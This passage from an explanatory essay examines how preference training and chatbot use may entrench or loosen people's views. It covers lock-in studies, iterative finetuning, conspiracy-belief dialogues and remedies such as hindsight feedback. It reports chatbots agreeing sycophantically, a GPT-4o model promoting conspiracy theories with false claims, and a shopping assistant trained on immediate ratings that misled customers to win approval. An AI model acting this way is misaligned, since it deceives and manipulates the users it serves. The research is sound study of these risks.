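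The bends might also have come from a change in the mix of users. To check, Qiu and colleagues took the most active 1 per cent of users and estimated how each person's own diversity changed as versions accumulated, allowing for time, language and other factors. All six estimates, from different measures or selections of the data, were negative, but only two were statistically significant. The estimate for the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), and one of the others was entirely consistent with chance (p = 0.98). The agreement among the six is weaker evidence than it would be from six separate groups of people, because the estimates come from the same conversations and overlap heavily.

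Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the changes occurred. When researchers compare the periods before and after a date, the effect of anything else that happened around then can look like an effect of the switch. Even if the new versions did cause the changes, the feedback loop may not be the reason. A new version can differ from the old one in its style, its abilities and the requests it refuses, and any of these could change what people ask about. The lock-in hypothesis requires the changes to come from training on views that earlier versions had influenced, and the kinks can't separate that cause from the others.

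The measure also records which topics people write about, not their opinions on them. Users who disagree about abortion mention much the same concepts as users who agree about it, so falling diversity could mean that people's interests had become more alike while their opinions remained just as different.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the WildChat analysis. Qiu and colleagues recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own products. Outside researchers could approximate these with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users.

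### Retraining models on their own answers

Part of the loop needs no people at all. Even if nobody's opinions changed, a model trained on its predecessor's answers might exaggerate whatever tendencies those answers contained. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this and mostly found that it did not. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.)

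The researchers trained open models with up to 70 billion parameters on a few examples of one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or a superstitious belief in luck. They then had each model write new answers, trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate those answers, and repeated the cycle. An AI judge scored each generation from 1 to 100 on how strongly it showed the trait. The researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

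When the models imitated their predecessors' chat answers, traits usually faded or stayed about the same. Some traits grew stronger, but small changes in the setup could prevent this. With 24 initial examples, belief in luck grew dramatically in some runs, but with 26 it almost vanished. The researchers repeated several runs that had shown amplification, changing only the random choices, and it recurred in 43 of 170 attempts. When they also retrained the first model in the chain, it recurred in one of 170. In another version of the experiment, the models wrote free-standing documents, as a stand-in for AI text that is published on the web and ends up in later training data. Only 12 of 270 such runs amplified a trait. When amplification occurred, the answers often became incoherent, and in one case they turned into strings of lucky emojis.

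These results are evidence against a simple snowball effect, in which any bias grows merely because one model learns from another's text. Roe and colleagues explain that each round of imitation tends to weaken the trait slightly, and nothing in the procedure rewards an answer for showing more of the trait than the last one did.

Preference training does contain such a reward, and it produced different results. Roe and colleagues used DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers. In each cycle they labelled the newest model's answer as preferred and the original model's answer as rejected, to simulate users who come to like whatever the current model does. When each cycle continued from the latest model, belief in luck and a mystical, effusive tone increased reliably, in some runs nearly to the maximum. Misanthropy increased moderately, and the tendency to give harmful financial advice barely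 increased. The answers mostly stayed coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits generally did not change. They grew in only one configuration, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

The penalty in the training objective helps to explain the difference. It penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, but if every cycle starts where the last one finished, the starting point moves too. Suppose a model agrees with users half the time, 60 per cent of raters prefer agreement, and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.5. At the exact optimum, one cycle multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.25, which takes the model to 69 per cent. A second cycle multiplies the odds by 2.25 again if it continues from there, but reaches the same 69 per cent if it starts from the original model.

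The last column of the table covers a case that Roe and colleagues did not test. Here the developer starts afresh every time, but after each cycle the share of raters who prefer agreement moves a tenth of the way towards the model's rate of agreement.

| Cycle | Continue from the latest model, raters unchanged | Start afresh, raters unchanged | Start afresh, raters influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
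| 2 | 84% | 69% | 71% |
| 5 | 98% | 69% | 76% |
| 10 | over 99% | 69% | 85% |

Retraining from scratch removes the effects of earlier training on the model, but the raters are still influenced by earlier models. In this example, the share of raters who prefer agreement rises from 60 to 71 per cent by the tenth cycle. This drift depends on the model agreeing more often than raters prefer. With $\beta = 1$ and the same even start, the model's rate of agreement would match the share of raters who prefer it, so that share would not change.

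Roe and colleagues advise developers to limit the number of successive rounds of preference training. They name sycophancy as a natural candidate for amplification, since users may consistently reward it, but it was not among the four traits they tested with DPO. Their data sets were tiny by commercial standards, and no people took part. The experiments show that repeated preference training can amplify a trait if people keep favouring the newest model, but not whether people would do so.

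### People inside the loop

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied people both as a source of training data for an AI system and as its users. They showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

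New participants then judged sets of faces. After each set, they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Before they had seen any of its answers, they chose "more sad" 50 per cent of the time. Over 300 trials they learned the classifier's bias, and their first answers, given before they saw its answer for that set, became steadily more biased, reaching 61 per cent "more sad" in the last block. When the researchers replaced the classifier with another group of people, the bias did not grow. Participants who thought the classifier was a person also became more biased, but less so, which suggests that part of the effect came from their respect for AI.

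The classifier exaggerated the original bias because the training answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a slight tilt towards "more sad", it only reproduced the tilt, but when they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it called every set "more sad". If nothing else in the data helps predict the answer, the best strategy is to always choose the more common one. Preference training can similarly lead a model to give the answer favoured by a small majority almost every time, and the effect may be greatest on questions where people's judgements are most inconsistent.

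This is good evidence that a bias can pass from people to an AI system and come back larger. But nobody retrained the classifier on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would have kept growing, levelled off or faded. A judgement about faces seen for half a second is also much easier to shift than an opinion someone has argued for, and the task gave participants little to learn from except the classifier. Glickman and Sharot also found that people's judgements improved when the AI was accurate, so the loop can spread accuracy as well as error.

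Later experiments have placed language models and people in the same network. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) reports preliminary results in which mixed networks ended less polarised than the others and had the most agreement between neighbours. The language models may have helped by writing statements that combined several points of view. This could be good news, because finding common ground does not in itself entrench people's views. But Qiu and colleagues treat a loss of diversity as a warning sign, and final polarisation alone can't distinguish a fair compromise from everyone drifting towards the models' opinion.

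How much diversity survives seems to depend on the mix of human and AI input. In an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues, summarised in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), groups made up entirely of AI systems lost diversity as they revised one another's stories, while mixed groups kept a better balance between diversity and creativity. *LLM Biases* (2026), a theoretical analysis of recommender systems, similarly concludes that when a developer keeps retraining on data that AI has shaped, the long-run diversity of recommendations depends on how much of the data still reflects choices that users made for themselves.

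None of these studies tests the full loop. In June 2026, *The social consequences of AI delegation* described the loop in which people's homogenised output trains the systems that homogenised it as still unstudied. To test it, researchers would have to train a language model on people's preferences, let some of those people use it, collect their preferences again and train a second model on the result. They would also have to train a comparison model on the preferences of a matching group who never used the first model. If the second model differed from the comparison model, the first model's influence on people would be the likely cause. Repeating the cycle several times would show whether the difference grows.

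### One shared loop or many small ones

A developer could try to avoid the shared feedback loop by giving each user their own model, so that one user's opinions don't affect what others hear. In the equations of Qiu and colleagues, a person and their personal AI form a group of two, and the threshold for runaway confidence becomes $\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the trust weights. Weights of 0.2 produced runaway confidence among 101 participants, but here their product is only 0.04, so the feedback dies out almost at once. Splitting the population into pairs of one person and one AI would prevent lock-in if trust stayed the same.

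Trust would probably not stay the same, though, because personalisation is meant to make the AI respond more strongly to one person. Suppose Joan says that her friend was perhaps a little selfish, and her assistant replies that the friend was clearly selfish. The assistant has expressed more confidence in her view than she did, which corresponds to a $\lambda_1$ above 1. If it doubles her confidence and she gives its opinion 0.6 times as much weight as her own, the product is 1.2, and her certainty can grow without any new facts about the friend. Qiu and colleagues conclude that lock-in can occur with any number of participants.

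Personal loops would do different damage from a shared one. In a large group, one person's odd early experience hardly matters because other people's experiences offset it. A personal loop has much less to offset it, so a single misleading incident could leave Joan far from the truth. Her neighbour, with his own assistant, could become equally certain of the opposite. Two friends who consulted their assistants about the same quarrel might both come away more convinced that they were right. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns of such personal echo chambers when a chatbot gradually adjusts its stance to the user during a conversation. Users who assume the chatbot is neutral may not notice the change.

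Small loops can also run much faster than shared ones. Each cycle of a shared loop requires the developer to collect data, train a new model and release it. A chatbot with a memory can store what Joan says about her friend on Monday and use it to frame its advice on Tuesday, without retraining. A product that combines shared training with personal memory could contain both loops, and if the shared training has led the model to agree with users, each personal loop starts with a higher $\lambda_1$.

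## When the effect is strong, weak or reversed

How much lasting difference an agreeable chatbot makes to Joan depends largely on things outside the chatbot, such as how often she would have changed her mind anyway and whom else she talks to. A small model shows how much these can matter. Suppose that a person has a 10 per cent chance each year of revising some view, and that a chatbot halves this chance whenever it is involved in the rethinking. These numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates. The share of such views that survive $n$ years is

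$$S(n) = \big(1 - h\,(1 - s k)\big)^n$$

where $h$ is the yearly chance of revision without the chatbot, $s$ is the share of occasions for rethinking that pass through it, and $k$ is the fraction by which it cuts the chance on those occasions. Without the chatbot, $0.9^{10}$ of the views, or 35 per cent, survive ten years. If all the rethinking passes through it, the yearly chance drops to 5 per cent and 60 per cent survive. If only a tenth does, the yearly chance is 9.5 per cent and 37 per cent survive.

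| Assumed effect of the chatbot | Views surviving ten years, out of 100 | Change from no chatbot | Part of the change in which reflection favours revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | – | – |
| Halves the chance on every occasion | 60 | 25 more | 5 |
| Halves the chance on a tenth of occasions | 37 | 2 more | 0.4 |
| Halves the chance on every occasion, for one year only | 37 | 2 more | 0.4 |
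| Raises the chance by half on every occasion | 20 | 15 fewer | 3 |

The last column assumes that, on reflection, people would have had reason to revise one view in five. Only five of the 25 extra views that survive in the second row therefore count as harm, because people had no such reason to drop the other 20. The same assumption limits the benefit of a chatbot that makes people rethink more often, since people would have had reason to make only three of the 15 extra revisions in the bottom row.

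Counting a fifth of the extra surviving views as mistaken assumes that mistaken views are no easier to revise than sound ones. Suppose people revise the mistaken fifth of their views at 30 per cent a year and the rest at 5 per cent, for an initial average of 10 per cent. If the chatbot halves both rates, mistaken views make up 55 per cent of the extra survivors after two years, but only 19 per cent after ten. The harm comes early because that is when people would have revised most of their mistaken views without the chatbot.

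The effect depends as much on how often people already revise a view as on the chatbot. Halving a 1 per cent yearly chance of revision raises the view's chance of surviving ten years only from 90 to 95 per cent, because people hardly ever revise such views. Halving a 50 per cent chance raises ten-year survival from almost nothing to 6 per cent. The assumed 10 per cent is close to the rate at which halving makes the most difference over ten years, so the example makes the case for concern look stronger than most other rates would.

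### Whether there is a settled view to revise

The model assumes that the person has a view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that raters often have none. They start from the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people answered almost at random when researchers asked them the same political question months apart. People apparently answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

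Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in training data by searching two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where one person had scored very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request to a chatbot is. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of the pairs from PRISM and 36 per cent of those from PluriHarms. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

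Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 PRISM cases in which a person had given clearly different scores to identical text. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that no preference lay behind the rating, and 14 as preferences the person had constructed on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Because the 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, the 57 per cent classed as non-attitudes does not apply to ratings in general.

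In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. Part of the gap may arise because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

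People can also fail to recognise their own choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment that secretly swapped people's stated preferences between unfamiliar texts. Participants did not notice 91 per cent of the swaps.

If a rater has no opinion about a greeting, training on the rating adds noise to the reward model, but there is no view to entrench and no better one for reflection to find. Samir also had no opinion on kidney sales before he heard the arguments, but a chatbot could give him his first opinion and then agree with it each time he repeated it. Joan's feelings about an old friend also differ from a score for "Hello". People's views on some things are stable. Most of the participants who returned for PRISM-X stood by what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave. The evidence on raters therefore reduces the set of views that training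 could entrench, especially on matters people care little about.

### Whether facts can correct the view

A gardener who believes in a useless slug remedy will find holes in his lettuces whatever his chatbot says. Joan is much less likely to see evidence against her belief that her friend is selfish, particularly once she has stopped seeing the friend. Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether facts can change someone's mind, because many believers have already seen evidence against them and kept their belief.

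Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then gave GPT-4 Turbo those reasons and told it to talk the person out of the theory. After three rounds of conversation, lasting about eight minutes in total, belief had fallen by 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than in a control group that had chatted about something else. In a second experiment the difference was 12.3 points. The effect was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

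These figures need caution because the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper in 2026. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. That September they posted corrected data, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the headline reduction is still about 20 per cent. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the journal's notice that the reanalysis was still under evaluation. It also reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

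The same researchers have since tried to find out why the dialogues work. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed or changed one feature at a time, with these results in the first of two experiments:

| What the AI did, or how the researchers introduced it | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Argued against the theory, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| Gave facts, with instructions to inform and not persuade | 11.6 |
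| Kept its answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Took part in what participants understood to be a debate | 11.9 |
| Argued after participants had learned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the first. The experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about half the original effect, so it could have missed smaller ones. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points and a full dialogue by 14.6, while belief in the control group fell by 1.4.

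Trust in AI explains only a little of this. People who trusted AI more did change their minds more, but even those with fairly low trust moved by about 11 points relative to controls. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports another experiment, with 955 people, in which such dialogues also worked when participants thought the AI was a human. Chatbots can also change minds by methods other than supplying facts. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot prompted believers to reflect on what they were unsure of, and their conviction weakened.

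The effect seems to be smaller when the model has few facts to give. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and of Charlie Kirk's assassination in September 2025. Almost nothing was publicly known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump. The dialogues still lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 7 points compared with a chat on another subject. In the Trump conversations, the model relied less on facts than it does with older theories, and more on asking questions and arguing for withholding judgement. A chatbot that knows only Joan's side of a quarrel could use the same tactics.

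### Whether other people correct it

A chatbot can apparently weaken a belief even when many of the people close to someone share it. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, participants said how many of the people close to them agreed with the conspiracy theory. Among the quarter with the most agreement around them, the dialogue still lowered belief by 7.3 points relative to controls. The effect did not shrink reliably as agreement rose, though with about 540 people in that comparison, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

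Having heard many objections before made no detectable difference. But people who remembered those objections as weak or unconvincing changed their views less, by about 3.5 points for each standard deviation on that question. The evidence for this is thin, and these people may already have been harder to persuade. Still, the result fits the worry that a chatbot that gives Joan weak objections could make her less open to a good one from her sister.

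The people around a chatbot user can protect a mistaken theory, but they can also free the user from the chatbot's influence. That depends on whether the user still discusses the matter with anyone else. The experiments on beliefs provide little evidence about this effect.

### The same technology in both directions

The dialogues that loosened beliefs did so because researchers told the model to argue against those beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue for or against theories that participants were unsure about. An ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against, and the difference in size between the two effects was well within chance. An automated fact-check rated 23 per cent of the relevant factual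 claims the model made when arguing for the theory as clearly false.

An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise to about 4.6 points and left the fall almost unchanged. GPT-5.2, a later model, nearly always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. Developers can therefore design models to favour accurate beliefs, at least where there are facts to check. But the remaining 4.6-point rise shows that a selection of true statements can still push people towards a false theory.

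Participants' ratings of the two kinds of conversation are more directly relevant to preference training. They rated the model that argued for the theory as more collaborative, with better arguments and more new information. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so that model affirmed their judgement while the one arguing against the theory challenged it. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, so people did not resent being contradicted. But a developer who trained on these ratings would reward the conversations that made beliefs less accurate.

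So a model can reverse entrenchment on questions with a factual answer when someone asks it to, but a person who holds the belief and uses a model at home usually asks for something else. In the revision-rate example, instructions and training help determine whether $k$ is positive or negative, and ordinary preference training does nothing in particular to make it negative.

### How much thinking passes through the system

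The share $s$ in the model applies to one view at a time. Joan might use a chatbot for only a tiny part of her thinking but discuss this friendship with nobody else, so $s$ is close to 1 for her view of the friendship. Someone else might spend all day with a coding assistant but discuss her marriage, where $s$ matters most, only with her family. Her $s$ for views about the marriage is near zero.

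In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the largest relevant study of real conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used automated tools to look for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or decisions that depend on their values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

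Some of their findings closely resemble Joan's case. Some users asked the model to judge a partner or relative, and it labelled the person "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribed what to do about the relationship without first asking what mattered to the user. Others had the model write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. They did this over 50 or more exchanges, coming straight back each time for the next instruction. A user who works this way has few chances left to reconsider without the system.

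Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they couldn't follow a user over time or see whom else the user consulted. A rate per conversation therefore gives no estimate of $s$, and it can make the problem look more evenly spread than it is. A thousand users with one worrying conversation each would produce the same rate as ten users with a hundred each, but those ten would be in far more trouble. Most of the measurements are also of potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person believed or did afterwards.

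Reliance may also be growing. In user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and different people may have been giving feedback over time. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. In a separate test on invented prompts, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred more disempowering answers to less disempowering ones. If developers train on this kind of approval, they could increase $s$ as well as $k$. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is consistent with this, since people who had an agreeing chatbot became more inclined to take personal problems to it.

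It can be reasonable to defer to someone else's judgement, as people do with doctors and with friends who have better sense. Sharma and colleagues accept that users may have a robust wish to defer. A person who asks a well-informed model about a rash may be more open to correction than one who relies on a hunch. Deferring becomes a problem when the question is what she values, because the model has no better evidence than what she has told it.

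### Whether the system remembers and adapts

A chatbot that agrees with whatever Joan currently thinks will also agree with her doubts. But if it has stored her January account, it can remind her of it when she starts to doubt, and so support her old view much as the fixed reward model did for Charlie.

Adaptation also made the correcting dialogues stronger. In the experiments after the Trump and Kirk shootings, some participants read a static list of the known facts instead of talking to the model, which could answer the particular reasons a person gave. The dialogue lowered people's belief in their own theories by 5.6 points more than the list did after the Trump shooting, and by 6.5 points more after the Kirk shooting. The dialogue differed from the list in other ways too, including its instruction to persuade, so adaptation may not account for the whole gap.

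The effect, then, depends on how the system uses what it knows about the user. If it has stored that Joan once fell out with her brother and later regretted it, it could mention this on the night of the quarrel, or it could leave it out because it has also stored that she dislikes criticism. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a user profile increases inappropriate agreement, which suggests that current models lean towards the second use. However, they measured the models' answers, not the effect on anyone's views.

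### How long the effect lasts

A change that fades within a year has little effect over ten years, as the fourth row of the table shows. There is fairly good evidence that the effects of dialogues that loosen beliefs last. In the first of the 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues, belief in the theory people had discussed was no higher after ten days or two months than right after the conversation. The result held when the researchers assumed that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original belief.

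The evidence is less clear on whether the loosening carries over to new questions. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a second gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. People who had earlier talked with the correcting model had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second incident. A preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Belief in conspiracies in general was 3.3 points lower, but this result was only just statistically significant.

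Entrenchment may not last as long as correction. People can recall a fact they have learned when the subject comes up again, but praise probably doesn't work the same way. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a few weeks of agreement did not make people steadily more certain. Beliefs that a model had talked people into were also easy to undo. When GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory and then corrected its own false claims, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to below its original level. However, the correction came minutes later and included an admission that the AI had misled participants, and most people don't get that much help.

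If the effect of agreement fades quickly, only continued use can sustain it. Joan would have to keep discussing the friendship for ten years, which people seldom do. A chatbot has many more chances to renew the effect on a political or religious view that comes up every week.

### Costly and irreversible choices

Even a short-lived effect can do lasting damage if the person acts on it. Suppose, again with assumed numbers, that 100 people want to send an angry message ending a friendship, and 40 of them would think better of it within a week. A chatbot drafts the message at once, and only ten of those 40 wait long enough to reconsider. The other 30 send it, then change their minds on the same day they would have anyway. A survey a year later would find no entrenchment in their opinions, but 30 people would have sent a message they otherwise wouldn't have.

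Sharma and colleagues found real cases of this kind. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to express regret, with phrases such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Their views had not stuck for long, but by the time they changed their minds they had already sent the messages.

People tend to correct a mistaken view when the choice it led to is easy to reverse. Someone who takes up running on a chatbot's encouragement and hates it can stop after a fortnight, and will have learned something. Someone who ends a friendship, leaves a job or refuses a treatment has less chance to learn, because they never see how the other option would have gone. They also have a reason to keep believing they were right, because otherwise they must admit a serious mistake. If Joan had only been angry, she might have reconsidered within a week. Once she has sent the message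 and her friend has replied in kind, she has new grievances, some of them accurate, which make it harder to reconsider even if the chatbot does nothing more to encourage her.

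## Training on considered instead of immediate preferences

A month after sending her message, Joan could probably judge the chatbot's advice better than on the night of the quarrel. RLHF needs people to compare answers, but its mathematics doesn't require them to do so within seconds of reading. A developer could have Joan talk through what she values before she chooses, or ask her again once she knows how things turned out. The developer could also train the model towards an agreed standard of good advice, or a forecast of how people's values will change, instead of towards her choices. Researchers have tested versions of some of these remedies, but none of the experiments measured whether users became more willing to revise their views.

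### Asking people after they have reflected

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, used reflection to build a reward model for one person. The person starts with a value, such as respectfulness, and sees a few varied examples of a system's behaviour. She says in her own words why each one is or isn't respectful. A language model then guesses which features she is judging by, suggests others she might consider, and asks what she thinks of them. If this changes her idea of respect, she goes through the examples again.

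The language model then judges fresh examples in the light of the conversation. For each one it gives a probability $p_1$ that the person would call it respectful and a probability $p_0$ that she would not. The person explains her verdict on the example with the highest uncertainty:

$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|$$

An example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, and one with 0.95 and 0.05 has an uncertainty of 0.1. The finished reward model is a language model prompted with the whole conversation, so it needs no further training.

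Blair and colleagues tried this in two studies. In one, 21 people judged whether a character gathering apples in a simple grid world behaved respectfully towards the others. In the other, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid harming someone. After the dialogue, which took 16 to 18 minutes on average, everyone labelled 50 scenarios. The table shows how often each kind of reward model correctly predicted people's labels. Guessing would be right about half the time.

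| Reward model | Respectful behaviour | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Built from the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Built from explained examples, without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| The same kind of network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue worked well with very few examples, four per person in the grid world and six in the car study. But the simple networks did better on the car dilemmas once they had 30 labels per person, without any reflection. People agreed with one another more about cars than about respect, which also explains why pooling everyone's labels worked in the car study but failed in the grid world. Blair and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a chatbot's answers.

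These results don't show that reflection improved anyone's judgement. Participants labelled the scenarios after the dialogue, so the dialogue had already influenced the labels the reward models had to predict. A model with a transcript of someone working out her idea of respect should predict her later labels better, whether or not that idea was better than her earlier one. Some participants revised their definitions because of features the system had suggested. Blair and colleagues welcome this because they think people construct preferences in unfamiliar situations rather than simply report them. But other suggestions might have produced other definitions, just as the order of the arguments decided Samir's view on kidney sales. A better test would have people label scenarios both before and after the dialogue, vary the suggestions at random, and ask for the labels again a month later.

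If the method worked for advice, it would stop Joan's first reaction from becoming the training target, but optimisation would still exaggerate majorities. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer the agreeing answer at first, but only 45 per cent still do after reflecting. With a starting model that agrees half the time and a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, training on the considered preferences instead of the immediate ones lowers the trained model's rate of agreement from 98 to 12 per cent. The 45 per cent who still wanted support after reflecting would rarely get it. A dialogue that shifted preferences by 15 points in the wrong direction would do as much harm as a good one would do good. Because a language model leads the dialogue, the method also gives the model's own leanings another way into the next round of training data.

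Careful thought also doesn't help raters who are wrong about the system they are training. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) imagine a rater choosing between a short road along a cliff and a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a car that never swerves, so a rater who assumes such a car will prefer it. If the trained car steers less precisely, it may follow her preference and drive off the cliff.

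To see whether such beliefs affect real choices, the researchers showed some people a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then saw pairs of clips of legal driving and chose between the faster and the more cautious one. Each group had 46 people after exclusions. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only choices that people were extremely confident about.

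Something similar could happen with advice. Asking Joan about her friend's dying mother is a good opening only if the chatbot can handle what she says next, and a rater who sees only one answer has to guess whether it can. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the system's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. Either would make raters better informed, but the developer's description of the system would then influence the preferences the developer collects.

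### Asking people once they know the consequences

People often rate advice by how they expect it to turn out, and the advice can influence that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards a model for making people too optimistic. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z;\theta)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[EU(s,z;\theta)\big]$$

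Here $\theta$ is the person's preferences, $z$ is her state of mind after the conversation, and $EU(s,z;\theta)$ is how well things are expected to go for her if the world is in state $s$. The formulas differ in where the beliefs about $s$ come from. Foresight uses the person's own beliefs $b$, which the conversation may have distorted. Hindsight uses the beliefs $P$ of a separate simulation that does not depend on what the chatbot told her.

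Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the shop's chatbot falsely claims that a set has 8K and she buys it 90 per cent convinced, the claim's foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Its hindsight value is −1, because the set is unsuitable. An honest answer, after which she buys nothing, scores 0 on both measures. Training therefore favours the lie if it uses foresight values and honesty if it uses hindsight values.

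Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. A larger language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, either straight away or after learning how the purchase had turned out. In one set of runs with immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two finished models.

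| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings barely distinguished the two models, although one of them regularly misled its customers. This is the clearest experimental support for any of the remedies, but it concerns mistaken predictions, not mistaken preferences. The researchers told participants what they needed, such as 8K resolution, and participants had no reason to change their minds about it. The same $\theta$ appears in both formulas. On a sycophancy benchmark where lower scores are better, the untrained model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.700 and the one trained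 on hindsight 0.667, so a large gain in honesty about products came with a small change in sycophancy.

Rating answers in hindsight would stop the chatbot from being rewarded for pleasing falsehoods. If it tells Joan that her friend is bound to apologise, and the friend never does, the prediction earns no reward. But while the shop simulation could look up the product's real features, a simulation of Joan's friend would have little information beyond Joan's angry account. Liang and colleagues point out that errors in the simulation don't give the chatbot an incentive to mislead, because its answer can't influence them, but these errors can still teach it to give bad advice. If simulated friends nearly always reconcile, the chatbot will learn to recommend waiting, even to people whose friends would go on hurting them.

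The developer could avoid simulation by asking Joan a month later. She would know how her friend had replied, but not what would have happened if she had waited, just as people who bought nothing in the shopping study got no further information. She would also want to believe that she had been right. And if the chatbot had spent the month soothing her, she might look back as contentedly as Alice did on her fast food. Delayed feedback corrects a person's errors about the world, but it reflects the preferences she has by then, which may have changed in the meantime.

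### Training towards an agreed standard

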